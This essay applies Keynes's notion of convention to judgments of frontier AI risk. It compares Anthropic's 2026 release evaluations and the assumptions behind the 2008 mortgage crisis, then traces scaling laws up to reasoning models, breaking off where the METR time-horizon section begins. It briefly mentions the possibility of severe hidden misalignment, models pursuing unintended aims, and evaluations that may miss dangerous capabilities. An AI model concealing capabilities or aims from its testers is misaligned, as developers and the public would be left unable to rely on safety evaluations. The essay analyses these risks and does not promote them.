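# Shared conventions that stand in for knowledge in judgments of frontier AI risk

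## What a convention is and how it stands in for knowledge

A convention is a shared assumption that people act on largely because others do, when evidence cannot settle whether it is true. The British economist John Maynard Keynes used the idea in the 1930s to explain how investors put money into mines and railways without knowing what either would earn. An assumption counts as a convention because of how people come to rely on it, whether or not it turns out to be true.

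People who judge the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, are in a similar position. They must decide before the evidence is in, and they rely on a few stock assumptions. They assume that scaling, the improvement of AI through more computing power, data or model size, will continue. They also assume that dangerous-capability evaluations, tests of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, will detect a dangerous ability in time, and that a developer whose model fails such a test will stop. Many expect warning shots, AI incidents short of catastrophe that could move people to act against a larger danger. Those who have no view of their own on a question assume that the average expert is roughly right.

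### One release decision

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives the company's reasons for thinking the release safe enough. Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. A version of the model without safeguards was also tested on running influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that Anthropic links to its second-tier threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed this result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy to measure anything further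 and its targets were simulated people.

None of this makes the release a mistake, but the results justify it only with further assumptions. The testers must have drawn out what the model can really do. They must also have looked for the kinds of harm that matter, an assumption that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states as a separate claim: "Threat modeling is sufficient". And new models must resemble old ones. The *Risk Report* cites Anthropic's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) is unlikely in the current ones, but it lists among the limitations of its case that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. An outsider who accepts the release must also believe that Anthropic would have held the model back had the results been worse, and that if the tests missed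 something, the first sign of it will be small enough to learn from.

Outside checks help to a limited extent. Anthropic reports that METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, reached findings consistent with its own view of how far the model could automate AI research. But when METR reviewed the equivalent part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covered older models, it concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. A finding can be correct even if the argument for it is inadequate. Somebody still has to decide whether to act on the finding, and conventions guide that decision.

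### Roulette and the price of copper

Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article restating the ideas of his 1936 book, distinguished two kinds of not knowing. A roulette player cannot tell where the ball will land but can calculate the odds exactly. Economists now call this risk. Nobody can calculate the odds for a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, or how soon a new invention will become obsolete. Keynes wrote of such matters, "We simply do not know," and this is uncertainty in the strict sense. He also described cases in between, calling life expectancy only slightly uncertain and the weather moderately so. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, points out that the American economist Frank Knight drew the same distinction in 1921 but treated it as either-or, without Keynes's degrees of uncertainty.

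Questions about AI fall all along that range. A tester can count how often a model refuses a fixed set of harmful requests, which is a fair guide to how it will treat similar requests under similar conditions. Predicting whether next year's model will have an ability that nobody has thought to test for is much closer to predicting the price of copper. Dow explains that this is because people who cannot list the possible outcomes cannot attach a number to any one of them.

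Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), rejected treating unknown possibilities as equally likely because it leads to absurdities. The probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows nothing about a model might divide them into "dangerous" and "harmless" and put the chance of danger at one half. If the same person splits danger into biological and digital, and gives each of the three possibilities an equal share, the chance of danger becomes two thirds, even though the person has learned nothing new about the model.

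The philosopher Frank Ramsey made a better objection in 1926, arguing that a person can always supply a subjective probability even where no objective one exists. Dow replies on Keynes's behalf that uncertainty is high precisely when people are unwilling to settle on such a number and act on it, and that the theory built on Ramsey's work does not allow for someone who declines to bet. Ramsey's point still has some force here, because forecasters do put odds on AI catastrophe, and a stated number is easier to check later than an expression of unease. But the number alone does not show how much evidence lies behind it.

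Keynes's *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his *Treatise on Probability* (1921), distinguishes the probability of a conclusion from its weight. The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while the weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes imagined two urns, one holding black and white balls in equal numbers and the other holding them in unknown proportions. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half from either urn, but the estimate for the first has more weight. Similarly, if two people both put the risk from a model at one in ten, one after testing it for a year and the other after reading a headline, the first person's estimate has more weight.

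Keynes admitted that he was unsure how much importance to give the idea. One complication, Dow notes, is that new evidence can uncover areas of ignorance that nobody had noticed. Something like this happened in the September release, when Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It explained that recent incidents during cybersecurity tests had left it more uncertain.

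### How people act anyway

Waiting for the uncertainty to clear is itself a decision, and often a harmful one. In the 1937 article, Keynes described three techniques people use to act despite the uncertainty while still looking rational to themselves and others.

They first treat the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants, and so ignore changes whose nature they cannot foresee. Anthropic does this to some extent when it appeals to its earlier models. Experience with those models is evidence, but its value for judging a later model depends on how alike the systems are.

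People also assume that existing opinion, as reflected in prices and in what firms currently produce, correctly sums up future prospects, and they accept it until something new turns up. For example, an official might see how much companies spend on data centres and conclude that scaling must keep producing gains for a long time. The companies may know something the official does not, but they may also be basing their spending on what other companies spend.

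The last technique is for people to set aside their own judgment, which they know to be worth little, and go along with the majority, who are "perhaps better informed". When everybody in a group copies the others in this way, the result is what Keynes called a conventional judgment in the strict sense. It can be well informed only if somebody in the group has looked at the evidence.

Keynes had put the matter more generally in chapter 12 of the 1936 book, where he wrote that the essence of a convention is to assume that the existing state of affairs will go on indefinitely unless there are specific reasons to expect a change. He added that nobody really believes this, since experience shows it to be most unlikely. Under such a convention, only people who expect a change have to give a specific reason. That requirement is hard to meet for dangers without precedent, because the specific reason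 may not appear until the danger does.

The rule is also ambiguous in a field that changes as fast as AI. "Things will go on as they are" could mean that models will stay about as capable as they are today, or that they will keep improving at the present rate. A sceptic may assume the first and an enthusiast the second, though both are following the same convention.

### Why conventions hold, and why they give way

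Keynes thought this behavior was reasonable. He argued that it would be foolish to give great weight to very uncertain matters, so people are right to let the facts they are fairly sure of count for more than their relevance alone would justify. A convention also lets people make long-lasting commitments. An investor who trusts it to hold need not worry about what a share will be worth in ten years, only about near-term news, because there will be time to sell before much has happened. Similarly, if developers, regulators and customers all accept that any model passing certain evaluations may be sold, they can plan around the same tests without reopening the whole question at every release.

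This comfort depends on being able to sell, and investors cannot all sell at once. Selling shares in a mine or a railway also doesn't undo the investment in it. Keynes wrote that investments which are "fixed" for the community become "liquid" for the individual. Similarly, a forecaster can change an estimate of AI risk in an afternoon, but a society that depends on a technology cannot reverse course so quickly. When conventions change, they also change violently, because a valuation based on the opinions of many poorly informed people has no strong conviction to hold it steady. Lenders who had relied on house prices and credit ratings experienced this in 2007 and 2008.

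It would be natural to put such collapses down to panic. The economist Keiran Sharpe, in *Mervyn King and Maynard Keynes on Money and Uncertainty*, shows that they need no panic at all. He divides a person's belief into a part that rests on objective evidence, a part that rests on consensus, and a part that is private opinion, and he supposes that people trust the last part least. Where they trust consensus as much as objective evidence, the value they put on a course of action is

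V = E + (β − 1) × E_B

Here E is the expected payoff given everything the person believes. E_B is the expected payoff when only belief backed by evidence or consensus is counted and the rest is treated as if the worst outcome would follow. β, which is at least 1, measures how much more the person trusts backed belief than private opinion.

Suppose a project pays 100 if a certain assumption holds and nothing if it fails. The investor gives the assumption a 60 per cent chance: 30 points come from objective evidence, 20 from consensus and 10 from private opinion. With β at 3, the project is worth 60 + 2 × 50, or 160. If the consensus dissolves but the investor, thinking it over alone, still arrives at 60 per cent, the value drops by a quarter to 60 + 2 × 30, or 120. Everyone else who relied on the same consensus makes the same adjustment at the same time. In Sharpe's account, shared beliefs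 are so firm while business goes on as usual that they work almost like known probabilities. Once business is no longer usual, there may be no shared beliefs to consult, and people who were calculating calmly become extremely cautious.

Sharpe offers a model but no data, on AI or anything else. The model is useful here for identifying weaknesses that many decisions share. If many release decisions depend on one testing method and that method turns out to have a blind spot, confidence in all of those decisions will fall together.

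### Conventions that can be false

Economists have no agreed definition of a convention, but *Are Conventions Solutions?*, a paper on the competing schools, finds four features that they widely accept. Conventions are arbitrary, they involve both regularities in behaviour and coordination between people, and they are responses to uncertainty.

The standard example of a convention is the side of the road on which people drive. Either side works as long as everyone chooses the same one. The assumptions about AI are arbitrary only in the weaker sense that the evidence leaves room for others. More importantly, unlike the rule of the road, they can be wrong even if everyone shares them. For example, the whole industry may believe that its tests catch dangerous capabilities when the tests actually miss some.

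Economists disagree about the fourth feature. Mainstream theorists tend to treat uncertainty as a form of risk, and see a convention as a way to reduce it and steady people's expectations. Followers of Keynes, and a separate school that studies conventions as institutions, dispute this. The disagreement matters in practice because when developers and regulators agree on how to test a model, they become less uncertain about what the others will do, but no less uncertain about the model.

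### Four questions to put to an assumption

Calling a belief a convention leaves open whether it is sound. Four questions help to find out.

Relying on a convention should require more evidence when the stakes are higher. A rough guess about next year's models may be good enough for setting a research budget but not nearly enough for ruling out that those models could help with a new weapon.

People may hold a convention because others hold it. Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will pick, not the ones they find prettiest. He also remarked that it is better for one's reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally. Where people have such incentives, a hundred who agree may include only a few who judged independently. The others may still be right, but their agreement adds little evidence.

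*What decision does it permit?* Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November announcement of the next version, says the company can offer Fable to all users because of strong safeguards against misuse. Doubt that the safeguards work is therefore a reason to question the general release, but not the restricted one.

A breaking condition is an observation, named in advance, that should make people give up a convention. Without one, each new result can pass as a small change from the last. Mowshowitz (2026) complained that such a condition was missing in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the safety tests for that release. He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the higher threshold for biological weapons, and he thought the company's method led to good decisions most of the time. But he described the method as gathering data, watching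 the numbers go up and then deciding by feel. In one exercise, expert teams used the model to write biological research proposals, and no proposal so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz wanted to know what higher score would have triggered the threshold.

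## The conventions that failed before the 2008 financial crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks, investors and regulators relied on four assumptions about American mortgages: that house prices would not fall nationwide, that AAA bonds (those with the top credit rating) were safe, that spreading a risk among many holders made it smaller, and that trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit histories) would stay contained. These were conventions in Keynes's sense, because people expected the recent past to continue and trusted that others who did the same had good reasons. Each assumption had evidence behind it, but the last three depended on house prices and failed within about two years of the first nationwide fall.

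### House prices do not fall nationally

In December 2005, analysts at a large investment bank told clients that a national fall in house prices was a remote risk, since prices had not fallen in any year since at least 1972. Regional slumps had each come with a deep regional recession, and few economists expected a national one. *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis* (Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, 2009) quotes this report and many others from five large banks, identified only by letter. The December 2005 report came from Bank A, and an analyst at Bank D predicted that house prices would "rust but not bust".

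The historical record gave weaker support than it appeared to. Analysts at Bank E pointed out in November 2005 that it held only for house prices not adjusted for inflation, and that real prices had fallen many times. The loan records were even shorter because lenders had made hardly any subprime loans before 1998, so analysts had to estimate default rates from years when prices mostly rose.

Rising house prices also kept defaults low, which made the loans look safer than they were. A borrower who loses a job can sell a house that has gained value and repay the loan, or refinance. Bank C's analysts showed how much this mattered by comparing cities in April 2006. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen 88 per cent since borrowers took out their loans, 2 per cent of the loans were in arrears. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen 6 per cent, 20 per cent were in arrears.

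Nearly everyone in the market needed house prices to hold up. Subprime lending grew from about $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, or 22 per cent of all new mortgages, according to *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009). Many of these loans went to people whose income nobody had verified. Investors knew this, because lenders marked each loan with a code showing whether they had checked the borrower's income and assets. *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) argues that investors bought such loans anyway because they expected rising house prices to cover any losses from default.

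House prices peaked in mid-2006 and were falling nationally by the end of September, although the figures weren't published until the end of the year. Bank C's analysts saw "early stabilization signs" in December 2006 and "continued stabilization" in March 2007. In September 2007 they thought prices were near the bottom, but in November they reported double-digit declines. By 2011 the Case-Shiller index of 20 cities had fallen more than 30 per cent. A simple breaking condition, such as one quarter of falling national prices, would have been triggered by the end of 2006, more than half a year before the wider crisis began.

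### What analysts knew in 2005

Gerardi and colleagues, all economists in the Federal Reserve system, separate two mistakes that investors could have made. They write the growth of foreclosures over time as

df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt

Investors might have misjudged how strongly foreclosures respond to house prices (df/dp) or how house prices would change over time (dp/dt).

Gerardi and colleagues tested whether anyone could have estimated in time how foreclosures would respond to falling house prices (df/dp), using default models built from data that existed before 2005. One model used Massachusetts property records from 2000 to 2004, when almost no homeowner owed more than the house was worth. Given the later path of prices, it accounted for about 85 per cent of the foreclosures by the end of 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans in 2004, and 63 per cent among those who had bought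 in 2005. A model fitted to the years from 1990 to 2004, which included a local price slump, accounted for only a third of the foreclosures among the 2005 buyers. The response was therefore hard to estimate exactly, but the data indicated that foreclosures would rise greatly if prices fell.

Analysts at the banks understood this. In August 2005 a team at Lehman Brothers set out five scenarios for a pool of new subprime loans and gave each one a probability and a forecast of total losses. Gerardi and colleagues call the bank "Bank B", and Foote and colleagues later identified it as Lehman.

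| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Up 11% a year throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
| Modestly aggressive | Up 8% a year throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | Flat for three years, then up 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | Down 5% a year for three years, then up 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

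Weighting the loss in each scenario by its probability gives an average of 6.0 per cent, close to the base case. Prices actually fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 analysts expected losses of about 22 per cent on comparable loans. Lehman's forecast of the losses from a price fall was roughly right, if a little low, but it was wrong to give the meltdown scenario a probability of only 5 per cent. If the team had swapped the probabilities of the base and meltdown scenarios, the same loss figures would have given an average of 11.2 per cent.

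The analysts had no national fall in house prices in their data from which to calculate that 5 per cent, although it looked like a calculated risk. Data from a longer period might have made them more cautious. The economist Robert Shiller had found that house prices rose by less than 1 per cent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004, and Foote and colleagues consider even Lehman's base case optimistic by that standard.

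Other banks' forecasts were similar. Bank C's 2006 estimates, applied to a 20 per cent fall in prices, implied that 35 per cent of loans would be in arrears by May 2008. The actual figure was 39 per cent. Even so, Gerardi and colleagues found no report from 2005 or 2006 that put the whole story together. The reports show what analysts were willing to tell clients, which may not be what they believed, because the banks also sold mortgage bonds to those clients.

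### A AAA rating means safe

Investors trusted AAA ratings because they had an excellent record. Standard & Poor's, one of the three main rating agencies, gave its top rating to 6,137 mortgage securities between 1978 and 2004. It later downgraded 0.5 per cent of them, and 0.07 per cent defaulted. Some investors could buy only highly rated bonds, and regulators required banks to hold half as much capital against AAA securities as against other investment-grade securities. About 60 per cent of securities built from pools of loans or bonds had the top rating, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate bonds.

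Banks made safe-looking securities out of risky loans by pooling the loans and selling claims on the pool, known as tranches, ranked by priority of repayment. Holders of the junior tranche bear the first losses, and holders of the senior tranche lose money only once the junior tranche is worthless.

Coval and colleagues illustrate this with two bonds. Each pays $1, or nothing if it defaults, and each has a 10 per cent chance of default. The junior tranche pays $1 only if both bonds pay, while the senior tranche pays $1 unless both default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of both is a tenth of a tenth, so the senior tranche has a 1 per cent risk. If they always coincide, the senior tranche fails whenever the bonds do, and its risk is 10 per cent. Tranching has then achieved nothing for the senior holder. In general,

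P(both default) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is each bond's chance of default and ρ is the correlation between the defaults, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always coincide. A correlation of only 0.2 gives a risk of 2.8 per cent, almost three times the figure for independent defaults. The bonds themselves are equally risky in all these cases.

Before the crisis, banks repeated this procedure with the lower tranches of mortgage bonds, creating a type of collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. In the example, the junior tranche fails 19 per cent of the time if defaults are independent. A bank can put two such tranches from separate pools into a new pool, whose senior tranche fails only if both of them do. With independent defaults, that happens 3.6 per cent of the time. But if the two junior tranches always failed together, the new senior tranche would fail 19 per cent of the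 time, almost twice as often as any of the original bonds.

Small errors in estimates of default risk matter much more after the second round of pooling. In a larger simulation, Coval and colleagues built 40 pools of 100 bonds each and made a CDO from the middle tranches. When each bond had a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, the CDO's own middle tranche earned a AAA rating. At 7.5 per cent, its rating dropped into the BBB range, near the bottom of investment grade, although the senior tranches of the original pools were still AAA. At 10 per cent, the CDO's middle tranche lost half its expected payoff.

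The rating agencies considered falling house prices but underestimated the damage. In September 2005 Standard & Poor's tested a scenario in which prices fell over two years by 30 per cent for half of a mortgage pool and 10 per cent for the other half. It forecast lifetime losses of 5.8 per cent and no downgrades of investment-grade tranches. Bank A's analysts ran the same scenario and forecast more than twice the loss, but they remained optimistic about subprime bonds because they did not expect the scenario to happen.

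The rating convention failed in 2007, when Moody's downgraded 31 per cent of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, including 14 per cent of those initially rated AAA. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, reported in 2011 that Moody's had given AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, and that 83 per cent of those it rated AAA in 2006 were eventually downgraded.

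A downgraded bond can still pay in full, however. Using the Commission's data, Foote and colleagues show that investors lost money on fewer than 10 per cent of the AAA mortgage bonds issued in 2006, but on about 90 per cent of the AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs. The AAA mortgage bonds held up because the tranches below them, which absorbed losses first, often made up more than 20 per cent of the pool. If a lender recovers half of each foreclosed loan, a 20 per cent cushion means that 40 per cent of borrowers can lose their homes before the senior holders lose money. The CDOs had cushions too, but the CDOs were built from the lower tranches of mortgage bonds, which a general fall in house prices would wipe out together.

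Different people had assessed the two products. Mortgage analysts modelled individual loans and could see that falling house prices would push many borrowers into default at once. CDO analysts estimated correlations from past market data, which contained no period when many BBB tranches had failed together. Mortgage analysts at the Swiss bank UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB tranches of subprime deals, while UBS was issuing and investing in CDOs made from such tranches.

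### Spreading risk reduces it

Spreading risk does reduce some risks. One borrower's illness or divorce is unrelated to another's, so in a pool of thousands such misfortunes average out. Bankers had first built CDOs from corporate debt, and past correlations in that debt proved a good guide even during the crisis. Selling mortgages to investors also seemed to make the financial system safer, because banks could pass the risk to pension funds and others better able to bear it.

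Coval and colleagues point out that pooling loans removes the risks peculiar to each borrower but leaves those that all borrowers share, such as a nationwide fall in house prices. A senior tranche is therefore most likely to fail in a severe downturn, when its holders' other investments are losing value too. A bond that pays out unless a hurricane strikes might have the same chance of default, but its failure would have little to do with the economy. Credit ratings measure how likely a default is and leave out the conditions in which it would happen. Investors who went by the rating alone had no reason to demand a higher return on bonds that were likely to default in a downturn if they defaulted at all.

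The risk had also spread less widely than people supposed. Foote and colleagues report that six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 had both issued subprime securities and owned companies that made the loans. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch were among the six. Banks often kept the "super-senior" part of a CDO, which ranked above the AAA tranche, and some CDO losses were large enough to reach it.

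Some bond insurers sold CDO investors protection against default, and other firms sold credit default swaps, contracts that did much the same job. An investor who bought a swap exchanged the risk of mortgage losses for the risk that the seller could not pay. Sellers put up very little capital behind the swaps, as Baily, Litan and Johnson noted in *The Origins of the Financial Crisis* (2008). If house prices fell everywhere, many buyers would claim at the same time.

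The insurance company AIG was a large seller of contracts on mortgage CDOs. On a call with investors in August 2007, Joseph Cassano, who worked with the unit responsible, said he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which it would lose even one dollar on them. *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) cites the remark as a sign that people like Cassano believed in what they were selling. The US government had to rescue AIG in September 2008.

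### Subprime trouble is contained

In early 2007 it was reasonable to be calm about subprime loans, which made up about 13 per cent of outstanding US mortgages. The first sign of distress came in the first quarter, when an index of the cost of insuring BBB-rated subprime bonds began to climb after staying flat in 2006. The matching index for AAA bonds showed no trouble until August. Anyone who trusted the ratings could conclude that only investors in the riskiest tranches would lose money.

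On 28 March 2007 Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee that the effect of subprime problems on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained". The Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, made a similar forecast in April. Their forecasts were consistent with the size of the subprime market and the price of AAA bonds, but both men took for granted that the ratings were right.

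There was already reason to doubt that. Six days before Bernanke's testimony, the rating agency Fitch held a conference call on the subprime market, and a member of the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked what drove its model. Fitch's staff said the model relied on borrowers' credit scores and assumed that house prices would keep rising by a few per cent a year. They said it would start to break down if prices stayed flat for long, and would break down completely if prices fell by 1 or 2 per cent for an extended period. Asked which tranches a 2 per cent fall would harm, they said the damage might reach those rated AA or AAA. National house prices had already been falling for months at the time of the call.

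More signs came in June, when two hedge funds run by the investment bank Bear Stearns reported enormous losses on subprime securities. In July Citigroup's chief executive, Chuck Prince, acknowledged that the boom in cheap credit would end but said that while the music was playing "you've got to get up and dance". The wider financial crisis began in August.

In *The Panic of 2007*, Gorton (2008) asked how problems with subprime mortgages could end in a systemic crisis. Part of the answer, according to Foote and colleagues, is that everyone knew financial institutions faced hundreds of billions of dollars in losses, but nobody could tell which institutions would bear them. Banks became wary of one another, and trading stopped. The small size of the subprime market was therefore poor reassurance, since a sound bank could lose its trading partners because they could not tell it from an unsound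 one.

Bank A's analysts had anticipated part of this. In a brief aside in an October 2005 report, they warned that a downgrade of highly rated mortgage bonds could be disastrous for investors who had to value their holdings at market prices, even if the bonds paid in full. In March 2008 JPMorgan bought Bear Stearns in a rescue, and in September Lehman Brothers, whose analysts had drawn up the five scenarios, went bankrupt.

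### Beliefs or incentives

Economists disagree about whether people in the mortgage business believed in these conventions or profited from them while knowing better.

The argument that incentives caused the failure starts with the rating agencies, because the firms that issue securities pay for the ratings. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 per cent of its revenue from rating structured products, more than from corporate bonds. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found an April 2007 email in which an analyst at one agency worried that its model missed half the risk of a deal, and added that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". Calomiris (2008) puts more weight on the buyers of the securities. He attributes their unwise purchases to a conflict of interest between asset managers and the clients whose money they invested, though he also blames loose monetary policy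 and government policies that subsidised risk.

The Inquiry Commission's majority took a similar view, though four of the ten commissioners dissented. The majority called the agencies' failures essential to the crisis and blamed flawed models, pressure from the firms that paid for ratings, and the agencies' pursuit of market share. It also found that pay throughout the industry, from boardrooms to mortgage brokers, too often rewarded quick deals and short-term gains without proper regard for later consequences.

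Foote and colleagues reply that if insiders had deceived outsiders, they should have profited at the outsiders' expense, but roughly the opposite happened. Firms at the centre of the mortgage business took some of the largest losses, and Bear Stearns executives had put their own money into the two funds that failed. The biggest winner was John Paulson, a hedge fund manager with no background in mortgages, who made $15 billion by betting that house prices would fall. Lenders had also been selling their mortgages to outside investors since at least the 1950s, so the practice alone cannot explain a boom fifty years later. Issuers paid for the ratings of both mortgage bonds and CDOs, yet the senior mortgage bonds mostly paid out.

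This last point counts against the simple explanation that ratings were bought, but firms' losses are weaker evidence of what their employees believed. A trader who collects a bonus each year can do well from a deal that later ruins the bank. Better evidence would be what these people did with their own money when no bonus was at stake.

Cheng and colleagues used property records to test whether managers in mortgage securitisation knew that a crash was coming. If they did, they should have sold houses before it, or at least avoided buying more. The researchers drew 400 mid-level managers, mostly vice presidents and managing directors, from the attendance list of the industry's main conference in 2006. They compared them with 400 analysts who covered shares in large companies other than housebuilders, and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The share analysts worked for similar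 firms and also received boom-time bonuses, but had no special knowledge of mortgages.

Between 2004 and 2006 the managers were no quicker than the share analysts to sell their homes. In 2005 they made about 12 purchases of a second home or a more expensive one for every 100 homeowners among them, compared with 7 for the share analysts and 8 for the lawyers. After adjustment for age and existing second homes, only the gap with the share analysts was statistically significant. The managers were especially keen buyers in Southern California, where the bubble was larger than in New York.

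Their trades also turned out badly. Cheng and colleagues compared each person's return between 2000 and 2010 with the return from keeping the houses they owned at the start. By this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the share analysts. Among the managers, those whose firms issued mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those whose firms bought them, although one might have expected the issuers to know most about the loans.

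The Inquiry Commission had written that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions" before the collapse. If so, these managers did not act on them in their own housing decisions. The study has gaps, which its authors acknowledge. The managers were not subprime borrowers, so their purchases are weak evidence of what they thought of subprime loans in particular, and the records do not show whether they protected themselves in other ways, such as by betting against housing shares. It is also possible that nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available.

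The result makes it unlikely that most of these managers foresaw the crash and knowingly sold into it. The industry's incentives could still be to blame, because people whose pay depends on an assumption have little reason to question it, and Cheng and colleagues say their tests cannot rule out bad incentives as the cause of the mistaken beliefs. Foote and colleagues, who argue most strongly for mistaken beliefs as the explanation, also allow a role for incentives in why nobody connected the work of the mortgage and CDO analysts at banks such as UBS. They suggest that employees who saw the danger may have had no good reason to speak up, or may have spoken up and been ignored.

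## The case that scaling will continue

The belief that AI will keep improving as developers add computing power grew out of a 2020 finding about language models, most of them tiny by later standards. Its proponents now argue more broadly that models have grown more capable at a steady or rising pace since about 2019, that forecasts of an early end to the trend have been wrong so far, and that companies are still building data centres for the next round of scaling. They think anyone who expects the improvement to stop soon should be able to say what will stop it.

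### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Developers track its errors with a number called the loss, which is low when the model gave a high probability to the tokens that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), training text or compute, the total number of computing operations. For compute, the curve was

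L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss, C is the compute, divided in the best way between model size and text, and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, which is a cut of about 11 per cent. The next tenfold increase cuts 11 per cent from what remains. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute.

In the units that Kaplan and colleagues used, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of 13.5 per cent. Ten times the compute would cut that loss by 11 per cent, to 1.78, and raise the probability to about 17 per cent. These figures don't show whether the model has learned to write a working program. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would bring better results on useful tasks, and warned that its smooth decline "may hide seemingly qualitative changes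 in capability".

The curve was still valuable to developers, who can usually afford to train their largest model only once. They could train a series of small models, extend the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger one before paying for it. Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model more than five times larger but use less than twice as much text.

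Many developers took this advice, and it turned out to be wrong. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models and found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text, and it did better on a large range of tests. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, it scored 67.5 per cent, more than 7 points above Gopher.

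The earlier error came partly from the schedule by which the adjustments to a model shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run. Measuring models partway through a long schedule made training on less text look less effective than it was, which contributed to the advice to favour model size.

Neither group thought the loss could fall forever. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula

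L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

in which N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. More parameters shrink the second term and more text shrinks the third, but nothing shrinks E, which stands for the unpredictability of language itself.

Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other, and so the laws had to break down, by about 10,000 petaflop-days of compute, give or take a factor of ten. (One petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine doing a million billion operations a second.) They considered that point many orders of magnitude away, but Gopher, described less than two years later, used about 6,700 petaflop-days. At around that scale the 2020 recipe failed, and developers made further improvements with a different one.

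### From larger training runs to longer reasoning

The next difficulty, in November 2024, looked more serious. The technology news site The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's next large model, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic were also falling short of the companies' hopes. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and early champion of scaling, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text, had levelled off. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

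These reports concerned disappointing abilities and did not show that the loss had stopped following its predicted curve. An exponent of 0.05 implies that each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last. A company could have reached exactly the loss it predicted while its customers hardly noticed the difference.

By then developers had found other uses for computing power. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, many with answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to success. OpenAI reported that o1's results improved both with more of this training and with more time to think about each problem.

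In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of the record of AI capabilities and checked how well each predicted the later part. On three of four measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

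Progress did not speed up on Epoch AI's fourth measure, which is based on unusual machine-learning problems and allows only five attempts. The other three rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply, so the acceleration may be narrower than it looks. Developers also changed several things within a few months, so it is hard to attribute the acceleration to any one of them.

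In 2020, the claim that scaling would continue meant that the loss would fall by a known amount for each increase in training compute. By 2025, it meant that developers would find some way to turn more computing power into more capable models. This version is harder to refute, because people who hold it can treat a disappointment with one method as a reason to look for another. They can fairly reply that believing it in November 2024 was risky and that it came true. But they cannot claim the old law's precision for the new methods, because its exponent of 0.05 describes pre-training and doesn't predict how far reasoning training can go.

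### How METR calculates a time horizon

Since the loss does not predict abilities, people who expect progress to continue now tend to cite a graph by METR. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how widely it has spread. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, called the underlying test the best one available for extrapolating to very capable systems, and an engineer at Google DeepMind wrote that it was many people's introduction to the case that AI will matter greatly. People who expect rapid progress because of this graph are all relying on the same evidence, so the method behind it deserves a close look.

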